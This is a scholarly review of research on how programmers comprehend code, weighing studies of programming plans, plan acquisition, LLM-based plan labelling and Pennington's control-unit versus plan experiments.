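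| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice when a plan was at stake | No preference | Usually the plan | Usually the plan, about as often as intermediates |
| Time taken | Slowest | Faster than novices | Fastest |
| First choice when a rule of discourse was at stake | No preference | The conventional fragment, but less often than experts | Usually the conventional fragment |
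| Time taken | Slow | About the same as novices | Fastest |

The intermediate students seemed to know the plans already but were less sure of the rules of discourse. If so, the two are separate kinds of knowledge, as Soloway and Ehrlich had proposed, and programmers learn the plans first.

However, Davies's materials do not separate the two very well. One of his plan violations sets a number to 0 before a loop that reads it in, the same change Soloway and Ehrlich had used to break the convention about assignments. Another makes each positive number negative before taking its square root. That is a bug, and a reader could reject it by working out what the code does. The fairest test is the choice between the two `max` programs, since both work and only the name gives a reason to prefer one.

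Davies also repeated the recall experiment in BASIC, with two groups of 24 first-year students who had at least six months' experience. They studied a 30-line program for two minutes and then had five minutes to type it from memory. The program had five critical lines, and each student saw either a plan-like or an unplan-like version. At first, the two groups performed alike. Five months later, after one group had taken an optional course in program design, it recalled significantly more of the plan-like program's critical lines than the other group did. However, the two groups did equally well on a debugging test.

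This suggests that people can become reasonably competent in a language without showing the recall effect. It does not contradict the 1984 result, because Soloway and Ehrlich tested professionals. Davies concludes that the number of plans a person recalls is a poor measure of expertise. He also criticizes Soloway and Ehrlich for using plans both to explain expertise and as their only measure of it. That seems a little harsh, since they divided people into novices and advanced programmers by experience rather than their answers. But Davies is right that a separate test of skill would have helped.

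Détienne describes a different kind of extension, by Widowski and Eyferth (1986), who studied how programmers read more and less stereotyped programs. With usual programs, experts seemed to start from an idea of what the program did and read with that in mind. With unusual ones, they worked up from the individual statements. This suggests that experts can still understand a program when their plans fail, by falling back on a slower method, provided they notice that something is wrong. The 1983 experiment suggests that they may not notice.

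### Telling readers which algorithm they are looking at

Unplan-like programs take away a reliable clue or replace it with a misleading one. The 2025 experiment in *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* instead gave readers an additional clue they could trust. Its 56 participants (25 students, 16 academics and 15 people from industry) worked on a realistic Java program for running a chain of supermarkets. For half of the participants, the researchers added a comment above each relevant piece of code, naming the algorithm and linking to its Wikipedia article.

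In two of the four exercises, participants answered questions about what the code did. One program calculated average delivery times, and the other searched for products using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. In the other two exercises, participants had to find and fix a bug. One bug made the sorting algorithm Quicksort leave an item out of its later steps, and the other made a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, miss the last item in each part.

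The median score was 32.25 out of 40.5 with the labels and 26.25 without them. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040), but the labels accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with about 56 per cent for programming experience. Both groups took about 77 minutes on average, perhaps because many people used all the time they had.

The researchers then divided the participants into three groups by programming experience. The labels raised the average score by 8.3 points in the middle group, 4.1 in the least experienced and 2.3 in the most experienced. The middle group did better with labels than the most experienced group did without them. The researchers made this comparison after the main analysis, and with fewer than ten people in some subgroups, the result could easily be due to chance. Still, the pattern makes sense if readers understand code through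 schemas. The most experienced programmers can often recognise an algorithm without help. People with less experience may know the algorithm but not recognise it in unfamiliar code until a label names it. The least experienced may not know it at all, or may have too much trouble with the rest of the exercise to benefit from the label.

The labels could also help people who had no schema. Participants could search the web, and many said they found example implementations or outlines of the algorithm especially useful. Someone can compare the faulty Quicksort with a correct version on another page without any prior knowledge of Quicksort. A label without a link, given to people who could not look anything up, would be a better test of whether a name helps readers recall what they already know.

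Participants in this experiment knew there was a fault, because some of the program's automatic tests failed, and several said that the label helped them check the code against what each step of the algorithm should do. Détienne's observation that experts overlook errors when they are sure what a line contains might suggest that labels would instead make bugs harder to find, since a programmer who knows that the code is Quicksort could assume that it sorts properly. An expectation seems to be most useful to a reader who has a reason to check it. The people who wrote `count = 0` in the 1983 experiment had no failing test to prompt them to check.

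## How programmers acquire plans, and whether plans depend on the language

Experiments with unplan-like programs compare people who seem to have many plans with people who seem to have few, so they reveal little about how people acquire plans. Rist (1986), in *Focus and Learning in Program Design*, studied acquisition at Yale by following beginners through their first Pascal course.

### Building a plan from its central step

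In Rist's account, a plan has a focus, the step that directly achieves its goal. In the order-averaging program, the focus of the plan for counting clients is line 6, `count = count + 1`. A beginner without a counting plan works back from the goal to this line, then notices that `count` needs a starting value and adds line 1. Once the plan works, the beginner may store it as a schema. The next time they need to count something, they retrieve the whole plan and write its lines in the order they appear in the finished program.

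The order of writing can therefore indicate whether someone is constructing a plan or retrieving one. In a 1989 study, Rist had ten novices write eight Pascal programs each, and his statistical analysis showed a clear change from backward to forward order. Earlier studies had found only forward order, which he attributed to their novices already having the schemas they needed. His explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence of those schemas other than the order of writing.

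The 1986 study followed fewer people in more detail. Eight students began it, and one dropped out after the second week. The other seven each wrote four programs, which solved two pairs of problems. The problems in a pair needed the same plans but had different cover stories. Rist gave the students each problem soon after the course had introduced the statements it required, but before they had used those statements in assignments. In all, Rist collected about 50 hours of data on 30 programs.

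In one problem, an electricity company charges 9 cents per kilowatt hour for the first 350 hours, 5 cents for the next 275, and a lower rate after that. A customer who uses 400 kilowatt hours owes 350 × 9 cents plus 50 × 5 cents, or $34. The table shows the stages Rist observed in the calculation for customers in the second price band.

| Stage | Student's calculation | Charge for 400 kilowatt hours |
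|---|---|---|
| 1 | `kwh * .05` | $20.00 |
| 2 | `kwh * .05 + kwh * .09` | $56.00 |
| 3 | `(kwh - 350) * .05 + kwh * .09` | $38.50 |
| 4 | `(kwh - 350) * .05 + 350 * .09`, after considerable effort | $34.00 |
| 5 | The same, without apparent effort | $34.00 |
| 6 | `350 * .09 + (kwh - 350) * .05` | $34.00 |

Until stage 6, students wrote the new rate first because they were concentrating on the current price band. Rist regarded stage 5 as a retrieved plan still in the form in which the student had built it, and stage 6 as the complete schema. The order of two terms in a sum is limited evidence for that distinction, though the 1989 results support the general pattern. Rist also pieced the sequence together from the partly overlapping work of different students. One student wrote the stage 6 version without effort on the first problem, while another started from stage 1 both times.

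Two weeks after the electricity problem, the students had to calculate welfare benefits for unmarried mothers, with additional benefits that decreased as the number of children rose. They inserted the new figures into the old plans without apparent effort. Four of the seven even wrote a case for an unmarried mother with no children. They seem to have filled in a slot without checking whether the problem called for it. This is good evidence that they retrieved a plan from memory, but that plan may have been their own electricity program rather than a general schema.

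The students also had to write programs that read numbers until an end marker of 99999. On the first such problem, five of them wrote the statement that reads a number, then noticed that it had to repeat and added a loop. They usually didn't reconsider the loop until they ran the program and found that their calculations included the marker. One repair was to subtract 99999 from the sum and 1 from the count, either after the loop or by starting the variables at lower values. The unplan-like averaging program of 1983 also started them lower, and nearly all the advanced programmers who saw it completed it wrongly. So code that misleads experienced readers can be a natural result of building a program one step at a time. The students did not store any of these repairs as schemas but abandoned them or worked them out again, which suggests that writing a piece of code successfully once is not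 enough to make it a plan.

The order-averaging program keeps the marker out of its totals by reading once before the loop (line 4) and again at the end of each pass (line 9). Rist considered this solution extremely difficult for beginners, who tend to assume that each goal is achieved by a single piece of code. This is another reason plans with scattered lines may be hard to learn as well as to read.

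The order in which people write lines can depend on how easily the language lets them insert lines, as well as on what they remember. Davies describes a study by Green and colleagues in which Pascal programmers often jumped back to insert lines, while BASIC programmers wrote almost straight through. Inserting a line in BASIC could mean renumbering others, so BASIC programmers had a reason to write in order whether or not they had a plan. Rist compared Pascal programs only with one another, so this difference between languages doesn't explain his results, but his measure might mislead in another language.

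People can also go back to building a plan they have already stored. *Schema Creation in Programming* (LaToza, 2017), a summary of the 1989 study, reports that participants worked from the bottom up again when they reused a plan in an unfamiliar context.

### Experts and novices reading the same program

Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993), in *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, compared 20 students who had recently finished a first Pascal course with 20 professionals, who had a median of seven years' experience. Everyone spent 15 minutes studying a 135-line Pascal program that handled student data. The program had nine subprograms and meaningful variable names but no documentation. The researchers then took it away and asked 11 questions.

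Fix and colleagues asked some questions that required knowledge of how the program's parts fitted together. To check whether experts simply remembered more, they also asked questions about similar material that didn't require that knowledge. For example, they asked which procedures (named subprograms) called which others, and in another question asked only for the procedures' names. Because they ran 11 tests, they counted a difference as reliable only if its p-value was below .0045.

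| What the question asked for | Experts' average | Novices' average | Maximum | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which procedures call which | 6.03 | 3.40 | 7 | Yes |
| Names of the procedures | 4.25 | 2.85 | 7 | No |
| Goals of two particular procedures | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7 | Yes |
| Main goals of the whole program | 6.15 | 5.50 | 7 | No |
| Labels for fairly complex patterns | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4 | Yes |
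| Labels for very simple patterns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4 | No |
| Different names for the same data | 3.55 | 1.43 | 7 | Yes |
| Names of the main variables | 4.80 | 3.90 | 7 | No |
| Positions of subprograms in an outline | 8.8 | 6.7 | 9 | Yes |
| Which variables occur in which procedures | 5.63 | 1.65 | 10 | Yes |
| Positions that are the same in every program | 9.3 | 9.1 | 10 | No |

The questions about patterns are the most relevant to plans. The simple patterns included increasing a counter, and the complex ones included a binary search and a loop that read and counted items until the end of a file. The novices' course had covered all the operations in the program, yet on average they could label fewer than half of the complex patterns. This fits Rist's view that people build complex plans out of simple ones. Participants could see the code they were labelling, so the result doesn't depend on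 their memory of the program. But they had no time limit, so some may have worked out what the code did without recognising the pattern.

The comparison questions are less convincing. Both groups scored close to the maximum on simple patterns and fixed positions, which left little room for a difference. On procedure names, the experts scored about one and a half times as high as the novices on average. With 20 people in each group and such a strict threshold, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The experts may therefore have known more about which procedures called which partly because they remembered more procedures.

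The experts also explained how the two procedures worked much better, mentioning an average of 2.90 out of four points, compared with 0.85 for the novices. They knew more than novices about both the program's purposes and its methods. Some of them found it odd to study a program without a particular task, such as finding a bug, so Fix and colleagues claim only that experts can form such a broad representation, not that they do so whenever they read code.

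### Colouring the plans in Pascal and BASIC

Much of the evidence for plans comes from people who used Pascal. But if a plan is a schema for reaching a goal, a programmer should be able to use it in any language that can express the goal. Experienced BASIC programmers, for example, should recognise a counter even though its written form may vary between languages.

David Gilmore and Thomas Green tested this in 1988. According to Davies, they asked experienced Pascal and BASIC programmers to find errors in programs. Some programs were indented to show the control flow, some showed each plan in its own colour, some had both cues and some had neither. Gilmore and Green predicted which cues would help with each of four kinds of error.

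| Kind of error | Example | Cue that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A missing quotation mark | Neither |
| Control flow | A missing BEGIN | Indentation |
| Plan | Updating the wrong variable | Colour |
| Interaction | Setting a starting value inside the main loop | Both together |

The Pascal results supported all four predictions, but the BASIC results supported none. Gilmore and Green concluded that the content of plans does not carry over from one language to another, though they accepted that BASIC programmers might use other plans. Their BASIC programmers seemed to rely more on control flow.

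They also concluded that plans cannot be the deep structure of a programming problem, since even the Pascal programmers benefited from the colours only when looking for plan-related errors. If plans were the deep structure, they argued, making them visible should help with every programming task. That test is too demanding, because colouring the lines of a counter would not obviously help even someone who thinks entirely in plans to find a missing quotation mark.

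Gilmore and Green attributed the difference between the languages to role-expressiveness, their term for how easily a reader can tell from the text what part each statement plays. Pascal's many keywords help readers separate groups of lines. BASIC provides fewer such clues, and the same form of statement may either give a variable its starting value or update it. The explanation is reasonable, but the contrast is incomplete because assignments do both jobs in Pascal too.

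An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that notation also affects what people remember. In 1984, they wrote programs in two procedural notations, which list steps in order, and two declarative ones, which list conditions and the actions that go with them. The programs directed the travels of an imaginary gang. People answered questions about sequence, such as which action came next, more accurately with the procedural notations, and questions about circumstances, such as what must be true if the gang takes the bus, more accurately with the declarative ones.

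These effects were weak except when people answered from memory. People therefore seem to remember some features of a program's notation, whereas Shneiderman and Mayer assumed that readers convert code into a representation that doesn't depend on the language. Readers may still have general plans, since someone could remember both what a program does and how its author set it out.

### The effect of training in program design

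Gilmore and Green's two groups differed in field of study as well as language. The Pascal programmers were computer science students, and the BASIC programmers were engineering students. Davies argued that the computer science students had probably learned to break a problem into functions when they studied program design, and that this training might explain why they noticed plans.

To test this, he gave a similar task to 72 students with at least 18 months' experience of BASIC. Half were computer science students who had taken a two-term design course. The other half studied finance, accountancy or engineering and had no training in design. The course taught structured design but not the Yale group's plans, and its exercises did not require students to turn their designs into code. Each program had two errors, and students had 1.4 minutes to find them and five minutes to correct them.

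The trained group dealt with 56 per cent of the errors overall and the other group with 54 per cent. But the trained students did better with plan errors and coloured plans, and worse with other errors and cues. Davies concluded that BASIC programmers can use plans if they have learned program design. The training seems to have changed what the students paid attention to without making them better at debugging overall.

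However, Davies's experiment has the same weakness he found in Gilmore and Green's. His trained and untrained students were studying different subjects, so the computer scientists may have learned about plans in other courses or from other languages. He also did not fully reproduce the Pascal result. The trained group did better with coloured plans and better with plan errors, but he found no sign that the colours helped them with plan errors in particular.

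Davies's recall experiment provides better evidence, because its two groups of students started at the same level and then took the same BASIC course. The group that also took a design course recalled more plan-like lines. But those students had chosen the design course, so they may have been more interested in how programs are organised and might have improved more even without it.

If Davies is right, BASIC's notation does not prevent people from using plans, but it may still make plans harder to see. To separate the effect of notation from that of design training, he would also have needed Pascal programmers without such training. He thinks people have some plans before they learn to program. For example, anyone who understands averages knows that an average is a sum divided by a count. In his view, they lack a way to express such knowledge in code, and both a suitable language and design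 training can help. The differences Pennington found between FORTRAN and COBOL readers also suggest that notation matters.

### Testing whether a plan is one skill

All this research relied on experts' judgement to list the plans. Educational researchers can test whether beginners learn a proposed plan as a single skill. They define a knowledge component as a unit of skill or knowledge that they can measure with a set of tasks, and they plot how often students make errors on their first, second and later chances to use it. If counting is one skill, practice on one counting problem should reduce errors on the next, even if the problems are about different things. If "counting" covers several unrelated skills, practice may not carry over, and the error curve may stay flat or go up and down.

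*Validating, Refining, and Identifying Programming Plans Using Learning Curve Analysis* (2024) applied this test to ten plans, using student code from seven semesters of an introductory Python course. Error rates fell consistently for only some of the plans. Most of those plans had concrete goals that a teacher could explain in ordinary language. Error rates fell less consistently for more abstract plans and for plans defined by programming-language structures.

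This improves on choosing plans by opinion, because a proposed plan can fail the test. The result also modestly supports the idea that beginners learn plans by their goals. But concrete plans may simply be easier to teach, or easier for researchers to identify consistently in problems.

Error rates can fall with practice for elements of syntax as well as for plans. An earlier study by Rivers and colleagues treated syntax elements as the skills being learned, using data from 89 students and 40 problems. Demirtas (2024), in *Identifying and evaluating novel knowledge component models for programming skills*, notes that error rates did not fall for many of those elements, including for-loops and return statements. Demirtaş, Fowler and Cunningham, in *Reexamining Learning Curve Analysis in Programming Education*, repeated the analysis with more than twice as many problems and over four times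 as many students. They compared each student's first attempt with the most similar correct program, and counted an element as an error if the student would have had to add or remove it. This time, error rates fell for many elements.

Some patterns that a computer extracts from student code also pass the test. In *Pattern-based Knowledge Component Extraction from Student Code Using Representation Learning* (2025), students made steadily fewer errors on some of these patterns but struggled intermittently or persistently with others.

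So a falling curve shows that practice carries over between problems with the same label, but not that the label matches a unit in memory. A student who practises counting also practises loops and assignments, so all three curves may fall together. Comparing how well different sets of skills predict students' errors is a stronger test, and in the 2024 study more specific plans tended to explain learning better than less specific ones. Even so, a student who gets the counter right may have retrieved a plan or worked it out, as Rist's beginners did. Recording the order in which students write their lines would help distinguish the two.

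### Finding plans with language models

Researchers also have to decide which plans a student was trying to use, and this is difficult when the code is wrong. Demirtaş, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs*, had people label nine plans in 1,616 student programs. On their first attempt, two annotators agreed on 90 per cent of fully correct programs but only 66 per cent of partly correct ones. After they discussed their disagreements and revised their instructions, agreement across all types of program rose to 93.9 per cent.

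GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, identified exactly the right plans in 72 per cent of the programs, compared with 53 per cent for hand-written rules about syntax. The rules did worst on programs with syntax errors, because a small mistake such as wrong indentation can greatly change the structure the rules check.

Students who used the instructor's plans were also more likely to succeed. About 77 per cent of the programs that passed every test used these plans, compared with about 62 per cent of the rest. Choosing the right plan may help, but stronger students may be better at both choosing plans and writing code.

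Most lists of plans cover introductory programming. Jain, Demirtaş and Cunningham (2025) built PLAID, a tool that helps instructors find plans in more specialised fields, such as data analysis and web development. A language model generates example programs and candidate plans, which the instructor selects, edits and organises. To design PLAID, they interviewed ten educators who had identified plans for published research, then held workshops with seven instructors. In the final study, 12 instructors and teaching assistants each used both PLAID and a setup that resembled current practice. They designed more plans with PLAID and found the work less mentally demanding.

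This shows that PLAID helps instructors produce teaching material. The study measured the instructors' work and did not test whether students learn the resulting plans or whether experienced programmers in those fields already have them. The interviews also suggested that instructors choose plans partly for their value to learners, so finding common patterns in code is not enough to identify the plans they would teach. An instructor's list might therefore omit a pattern that every data analyst knows or include a helpful simplification that no analyst uses. Learning curves could show whether students acquire PLAID's plans as single skills, but testing whether analysts have them would require experiments with analysts.

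## Whether experts organise code by control structure or by plan

Programmers may know programming plans without using them to organise the code they read. In a 1987 study in *Cognitive Psychology*, Pennington tested whether control units or plans organise professional programmers' memory for code. She had expected to find that plans do.

### Two hypotheses with opposite predictions

Under the control-unit hypothesis, a reader first divides a program into sequences, loops and conditionals, using keywords such as `while` and `if` to find where each begins. The reader then gives each unit a local purpose, such as "set some figures to zero", and combines units into larger ones until they understand what the whole program does. These three kinds of unit are enough for any program. Under the plan hypothesis, the reader starts by recognising plans, which requires far more stored knowledge, perhaps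 hundreds or thousands of plans.

Pennington points out that researchers on story reading have had much the same argument. Readers know that stories consist of episodes, in which something happens, somebody forms a goal, and an attempt to reach it has consequences. They also have schemas for particular situations, such as what usually happens in a restaurant. Control units resemble episodes because they have the same form whatever the program is about, while plans resemble the restaurant schema because each has its own content.

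The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about which questions a reader will find easy. Someone who stores control units knows the individual operations and their order, but has to connect lines from different units to work out what the program achieves, so questions about operations and control flow should be easiest and questions about function hardest. Someone who stores plans knows the function, because each plan has a goal, and the data flow that links the plan's lines, so questions about function and data flow should be easiest. Neither hypothesis predicts that readers will easily answer questions about states, meaning what must be true at a given moment while the program runs.

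### Priming

Pennington's more direct test measured how close two lines of code are in memory. It relied on priming, in which people recognise an item (the target) slightly faster if they have just recognised another item (the prime) stored near it in memory. The usual explanation is that activating one item partly activates its neighbours.

Suppose the target is line 2 of the order-averaging program, `total = 0`. Line 4, `order = read()`, is in the same setup block but belongs to a different plan. Line 7, `total = total + order`, belongs to the same plan but is inside the loop. People should recognise line 2 faster after line 4 than after line 7 if control units organise memory, and slower if plans do.

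Other factors could also link these lines. Line 7 shares the name `total` with line 2, and line 4 is nearer to line 2 on the page. Pennington could not remove such differences from every comparison, so she balanced them across 32 targets, taking account of distance, shared names, similar syntax and whether the prime came before or after the target in the program.

### The experiment

Pennington chose 80 programmers from more than 400 volunteers. Forty worked mainly in FORTRAN and 40 mainly in COBOL. All had at least three years' professional experience, and the average was about ten. She took eight segments from four programs in use at Chicago-area computer installations, adapted each to be 15 lines long and make sense on its own, and prepared it in both languages. The order-averaging program is based on one of the COBOL segments.

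The programmers studied a segment for 90 seconds, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then typed as much of it as they could remember. They did this twice. After a third study period and more questions, they took a recognition test instead of typing the code. Pennington told them to concentrate on understanding the segment and not to memorise it.

In the recognition test, lines appeared one at a time, and the programmers pressed a key to say whether each had been in the segment. Seven of the 22 lines had not. They used variable names from the segment, but in operations that had not connected those names there. Half of the programmers in each language saw a given target after its control-unit prime, and the other half saw it after its plan prime.

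### Recognition times

On average, programmers recognised a target 105 milliseconds faster after a control-unit prime than after a plan prime, about 4 per cent of the 2.6 seconds they typically took. Among the quarter with the best comprehension scores, the difference was 237 milliseconds, or nearly a tenth of their usual time. If programmers relied on control units only when they failed to understand a segment, the difference should have been smallest in this group.

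The 105 milliseconds is an average of two very different results. Pennington had divided the targets arbitrarily into two sets, A and B, and people took about 260 milliseconds longer for set B. The table averages her figures over the two languages.

| | After a plan prime | After a control-unit prime | Effect of the control-unit prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the programmers | 2,609 ms (set A) | 2,765 ms (set B) | 156 ms slower |
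| Second half | 2,648 ms (set B) | 2,283 ms (set A) | 365 ms faster |

The first half of the programmers saw the harder targets after control-unit primes, which worked against the effect, and the second half saw the easier targets after the same primes, which exaggerated it. Averaging the two results cancels the difference between the sets. The design is legitimate, but the effect is less than half the size of that difference, which arose from an arbitrary division of the lines.

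Pennington therefore had good reason to test her results in two ways. An analysis by subjects estimates whether a result would hold for other programmers reading the same lines, while an analysis by items estimates whether it would hold for other lines. The priming effect was significant by subjects (p < .04) but fell just short of the usual threshold by items (p < .06), as did the larger effect among the best comprehenders. Some targets appeared twice in the list, once after each kind of prime, so each person saw the same line in both conditions. For these repeated targets, the difference again favoured control units but was not reliable.

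The experiment also had no neutral primes, so the comparison was only relative. Lines 2 and 7 may be less close in memory than lines 2 and 4, but still closer than two unrelated lines. The result is evidence that control units were the stronger organisation, but it does not rule out that plans also influenced memory.

It also matters whether Pennington identified the plans correctly. She based her plan analysis of the order-averaging fragment on the work at MIT. Plans have less clear boundaries than loops, and if her plans differed from the programmers' own, some of the plan primes would have been weak for that reason alone. Pennington accepted that both of her analyses might differ somewhat from the programmers' own groups, and added the comprehension questions partly as a second source of evidence.

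### Errors and speed on the comprehension questions

The questions gave the control-unit hypothesis clearer support. The examples below adapt her questions to the order-averaging program.

| Kind of information | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Does `total` start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Does `count` include the last order? | 21% |
| Data flow | Does the value of `count` affect `average_active`? | 28% |
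| State | When the program ends, does `order` have a particular known value? | 30% |
| Function | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

These error rates are high for yes-or-no questions, since guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to about 70 per cent of the questions on operations, 58 per cent of those on control flow and 32 per cent of those on function. The participants were professionals with ten years' experience who had studied each 15-line segment for up to four and a half minutes, but they often could not say what it was for.

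The differences between question types were significant both by subjects (p < .001) and by items (p < .03), so they probably don't depend on one or two badly worded questions. The low error rate on questions about operations is the least informative part of the result, because a person can answer one by remembering a single line. Comparing questions about control flow with questions about function is fairer, since both require the reader to relate several lines.

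The times for correct answers were more mixed. Programmers answered questions about operations fastest and questions about states slowest, as expected under the control-unit hypothesis. But they answered questions about function only slightly more slowly than those about control flow, and slightly faster than those about data flow. Pennington concluded that some information about function was readily available, but that programmers could not easily work it out if they had not already stored it. This is hard to reconcile with a pure control-unit account, because if readers had to assemble the function from control units for each question, even their correct answers should have been slow.

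### FORTRAN and COBOL programmers

The order of difficulty in the table comes from averaging two groups with different patterns of errors. FORTRAN programmers made fewer errors about function than about data flow or states. Compared with them, COBOL programmers made many more errors about function, did somewhat better on data flow, and did worse on control flow.

The FORTRAN programmers had more education and had programmed for longer than the COBOL programmers. Most of them had studied science or engineering, while most of the COBOL programmers had studied social science or the humanities. But neither education nor field of study was related to comprehension scores, so Pennington looked for another explanation.

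The FORTRAN programmers may have made fewer errors about function because they had understood more of the program. They scored better overall, and function may come late in comprehension. The quarter of programmers with the lowest scores showed the COBOL pattern, with many errors about function, and the quarter with the highest scores showed the FORTRAN pattern. Another possible explanation was the layout of the languages. In the order-averaging fragment, FORTRAN put the loop where the computer reaches it rather than at the end, which made the control flow easier to follow. Consistent with this, FORTRAN programmers did better on control flow and COBOL programmers did better on data flow among both the best and the worst comprehenders.

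Both explanations may be right, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the overall order of difficulty.

| Result | By subjects | By items |
|---|---|---|
| Faster recognition after a control-unit prime | p < .04 | p < .06 |
| Errors depend on the kind of question | p < .001 | p < .03 |
| Speed depends on the kind of question | p < .001 | p < .03 |
| Fewer errors overall in FORTRAN | p < .02 | Not significant |
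| The pattern of errors differs between languages | p < .001 | Not significant |
| The pattern differs between the best and worst comprehenders | p < .06 | p < .10 |

With only nine or ten questions of each kind, the differences between languages could easily reflect the particular questions Pennington asked.

### Short fragments, study time and older languages

A 15-line fragment without documentation gives a reader little idea of what the larger program is for, and so may leave little chance to use plans. Pennington replied that most research on programming skill had used texts about as short, including studies in which researchers attributed experts' recall to plans, so theorists who accept such texts as evidence for plans can't dismiss them when the results count against plans. She also argued that every large program contains stretches that the surrounding code does little to explain,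 so programmers must sometimes read this way at work. Her first reply is convincing, but the second shows only that such reading happens, not that it is typical. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, Shaft and Vessey (1995) found that experts read from the bottom up mainly when they did not know the field a program served.

The limited study time is a weaker objection. Participants had four and a half minutes for 15 lines, or 18 seconds a line, although questions and recall tests interrupted their study. If experts recognised plans as chess masters recognise positions, a few seconds should have been enough. The recall tests may matter more. People who twice type out a program from memory will probably write much of it in its original order, which could strengthen the links between neighbouring lines before the recognition test.

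Pennington herself raised the most serious doubt, which is that the languages may have shaped the result. FORTRAN and COBOL programs are lists of steps, and programmers of the time learned to think in steps. If they had still organised code by plan, she would have had good grounds for calling plans the natural way to organise it. Because they organised it by control structure, she could not tell whether the cause was the human mind, the languages or the training. She did mention some evidence that people remember instructions as procedures even when they learn them from a text that is not laid out as a procedure.

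Later experiments suggest that how programmers mentally organise code depends heavily on the language. Navarro-Prieto and Cañas (2001), in *Are visual programming languages better?*, compared programmers who used C, in which programs are step-by-step instructions, with programmers who used spreadsheets. A spreadsheet formula specifies where its data come from but not when to calculate. The C programmers seemed to understand control flow before data flow, as Pennington's account predicts. The spreadsheet programmers organised programs by data flow in every condition.

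In *An Empirical Study of Novice Program Comprehension*, Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck asked 75 students of C++ Pennington's five kinds of question. Three of the programs were lists of steps, and the other three were object-oriented, meaning they grouped data with the operations on those data. In one, a rectangle came with an operation that checked whether it was a square. With the lists of steps, the students made the fewest errors on questions about operations and control flow, much like Pennington's professionals. With the object-oriented programs, they did better on data flow and function than on control flow.

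This comparison was imperfect because the two sets of programs solved different problems and had only three questions of each kind. The students made more errors overall with the object-oriented programs (24 per cent against 13), but fewer errors about function, which a general difference in difficulty cannot explain. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck suggest that object-oriented code gives more explicit information about its subject matter.

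Another result casts doubt on the conclusion even for procedural languages. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck (1999) found that after first studying a program, expert procedural programmers knew both how it worked and what it was about, with the emphasis on what it was about. Most of these languages are now old, and *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, calls for studies of programmers who work with modern practices and tools.

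### Where plans could still come in

Pennington's results conflict with the strong plan account, which holds that experts understand a program by recognising its plans and organise their memory of it around them. If this account were right, line 7 should have been the better prime for line 2, and people should have found it easiest to say that the program computes an average. The results also weaken the analogy with chess, because a chess master recognises a great many specific arrangements, while Pennington's programmers seemed to begin with a few general patterns marked by the language's keywords.

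A weaker version of the plan account is still possible. The lines that compute an average are in three different control units, and a plan for averaging connects them. Readers could divide a program into control units first, then use plans to connect those units. Pennington accepted that plans may well help in some phases of understanding, and her experiment does not contradict the evidence that experts have them.

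Experts can also group code by plan when the task calls for it. Détienne describes a 1986 study in which Rist asked people to divide programs into groups of lines that "did the same thing". Experts grouped the lines almost entirely by plan, while novices used both plans and syntax. People relied less on plans when the programs were complex. Rist's instructions practically ask for groups based on function, so the study does not show that experts group code by plan unprompted. Robertson and Yu (1990), whose study the *Extended Online Appendix* summarises, had FORTRAN and Pascal programmers mark the main sections of programs and sort the programs by how they worked. They found plan-based groupings in both languages, so FORTRAN does not prevent people from seeing plans.

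Détienne argues that the two approaches are compatible, because a loop can be a schema just as a counter can. In her view, a theory should specify which kind of knowledge a given reader uses, depending on the language, task and working environment. That is sensible, but a theory that allows both kinds without specifying when each is used could fit almost any result.

In her final report on the project, *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) proposes that understanding has two stages, with procedure dominant in the first and function in the second. The priming experiment provides only indirect evidence for that order. It measured recognition once, after all three study periods, and included too few questions to show how people's answers changed from one period to the next. The idea that function comes later rests mainly on the comparison between the best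 and worst comprehenders, which was not quite significant. Testing the order directly required questioning the same people at two points in their work on one program, which Pennington did in her second study.

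## The program model and the situation model

In her second study, Pennington found that what programmers know about a program changes as they work on it. To explain the change, she used a theory of how people read prose, which van Dijk and Kintsch set out in *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* (1983).

### A text and what it is about

In this theory, readers can form two representations of a text. The textbase represents the text itself, including its individual statements, the links between them, and a smaller number of general statements that sum up whole passages. The situation model represents the people, things and events that the text describes. Suppose the directions to a station are to turn left at the church, cross the bridge and turn left again. Someone with only a textbase could repeat the steps in order, while someone with a situation model could point towards the station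 from the church, or look for another route if the bridge was closed.

Readers build the textbase more or less automatically, but the situation model requires inference and some knowledge of the subject, and they may never build one. Their purpose in reading also matters. Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck, in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, describe an experiment by Schmalhofer and Glavanov in which people who read to summarise a text remembered more of its statements, while people who read to carry out a task remembered more about the situation.

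The program model is the equivalent of the textbase for code, and represents the operations and their order. In the program model, line 8 of the order-averaging program adds one to `inactive` if `order` is zero, while in the situation model it counts a client who bought nothing that month. Researchers who took up Pennington's theory usually assign knowledge of operations and control flow to the program model, and knowledge of data flow and function to the situation model, which many of them call the domain model. They don't assign knowledge of states to either model.

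Van Dijk and Kintsch also suggested that the situation model depends on the textbase, because the textbase supplies the actions and events that need explaining. If the same is true of code, programmers should understand a program's procedure before its purpose.

### Forty programmers and a program about cables

Pennington invited back the 40 of the 80 professionals from her first study whose comprehension scores were in the top or bottom quarter. They worked on a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used in designing industrial plants. In programming terms, the program searches and merges files and does some calculations. Its real-world purpose is to allot space to cables in a building, which it does by finding each cable's size, adding up the sizes of the cables assigned to a space, and comparing the total with the size of the space. An introductory comment mentioned the wiring and the space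 for it, so readers did not have to guess the subject.

To make the task realistic, the experimenters told the programmers that a colleague who maintained the program was going on holiday and would return in 45 minutes to explain an urgent change. The programmers spent the 45 minutes studying the program on a screen, then typed a summary and answered 20 yes-or-no questions from memory. They then had 30 minutes to change the program so that it produced an extra output file and a list of exceptions. Afterwards, they wrote another summary and answered 20 similar questions. Half of them thought aloud as they worked.

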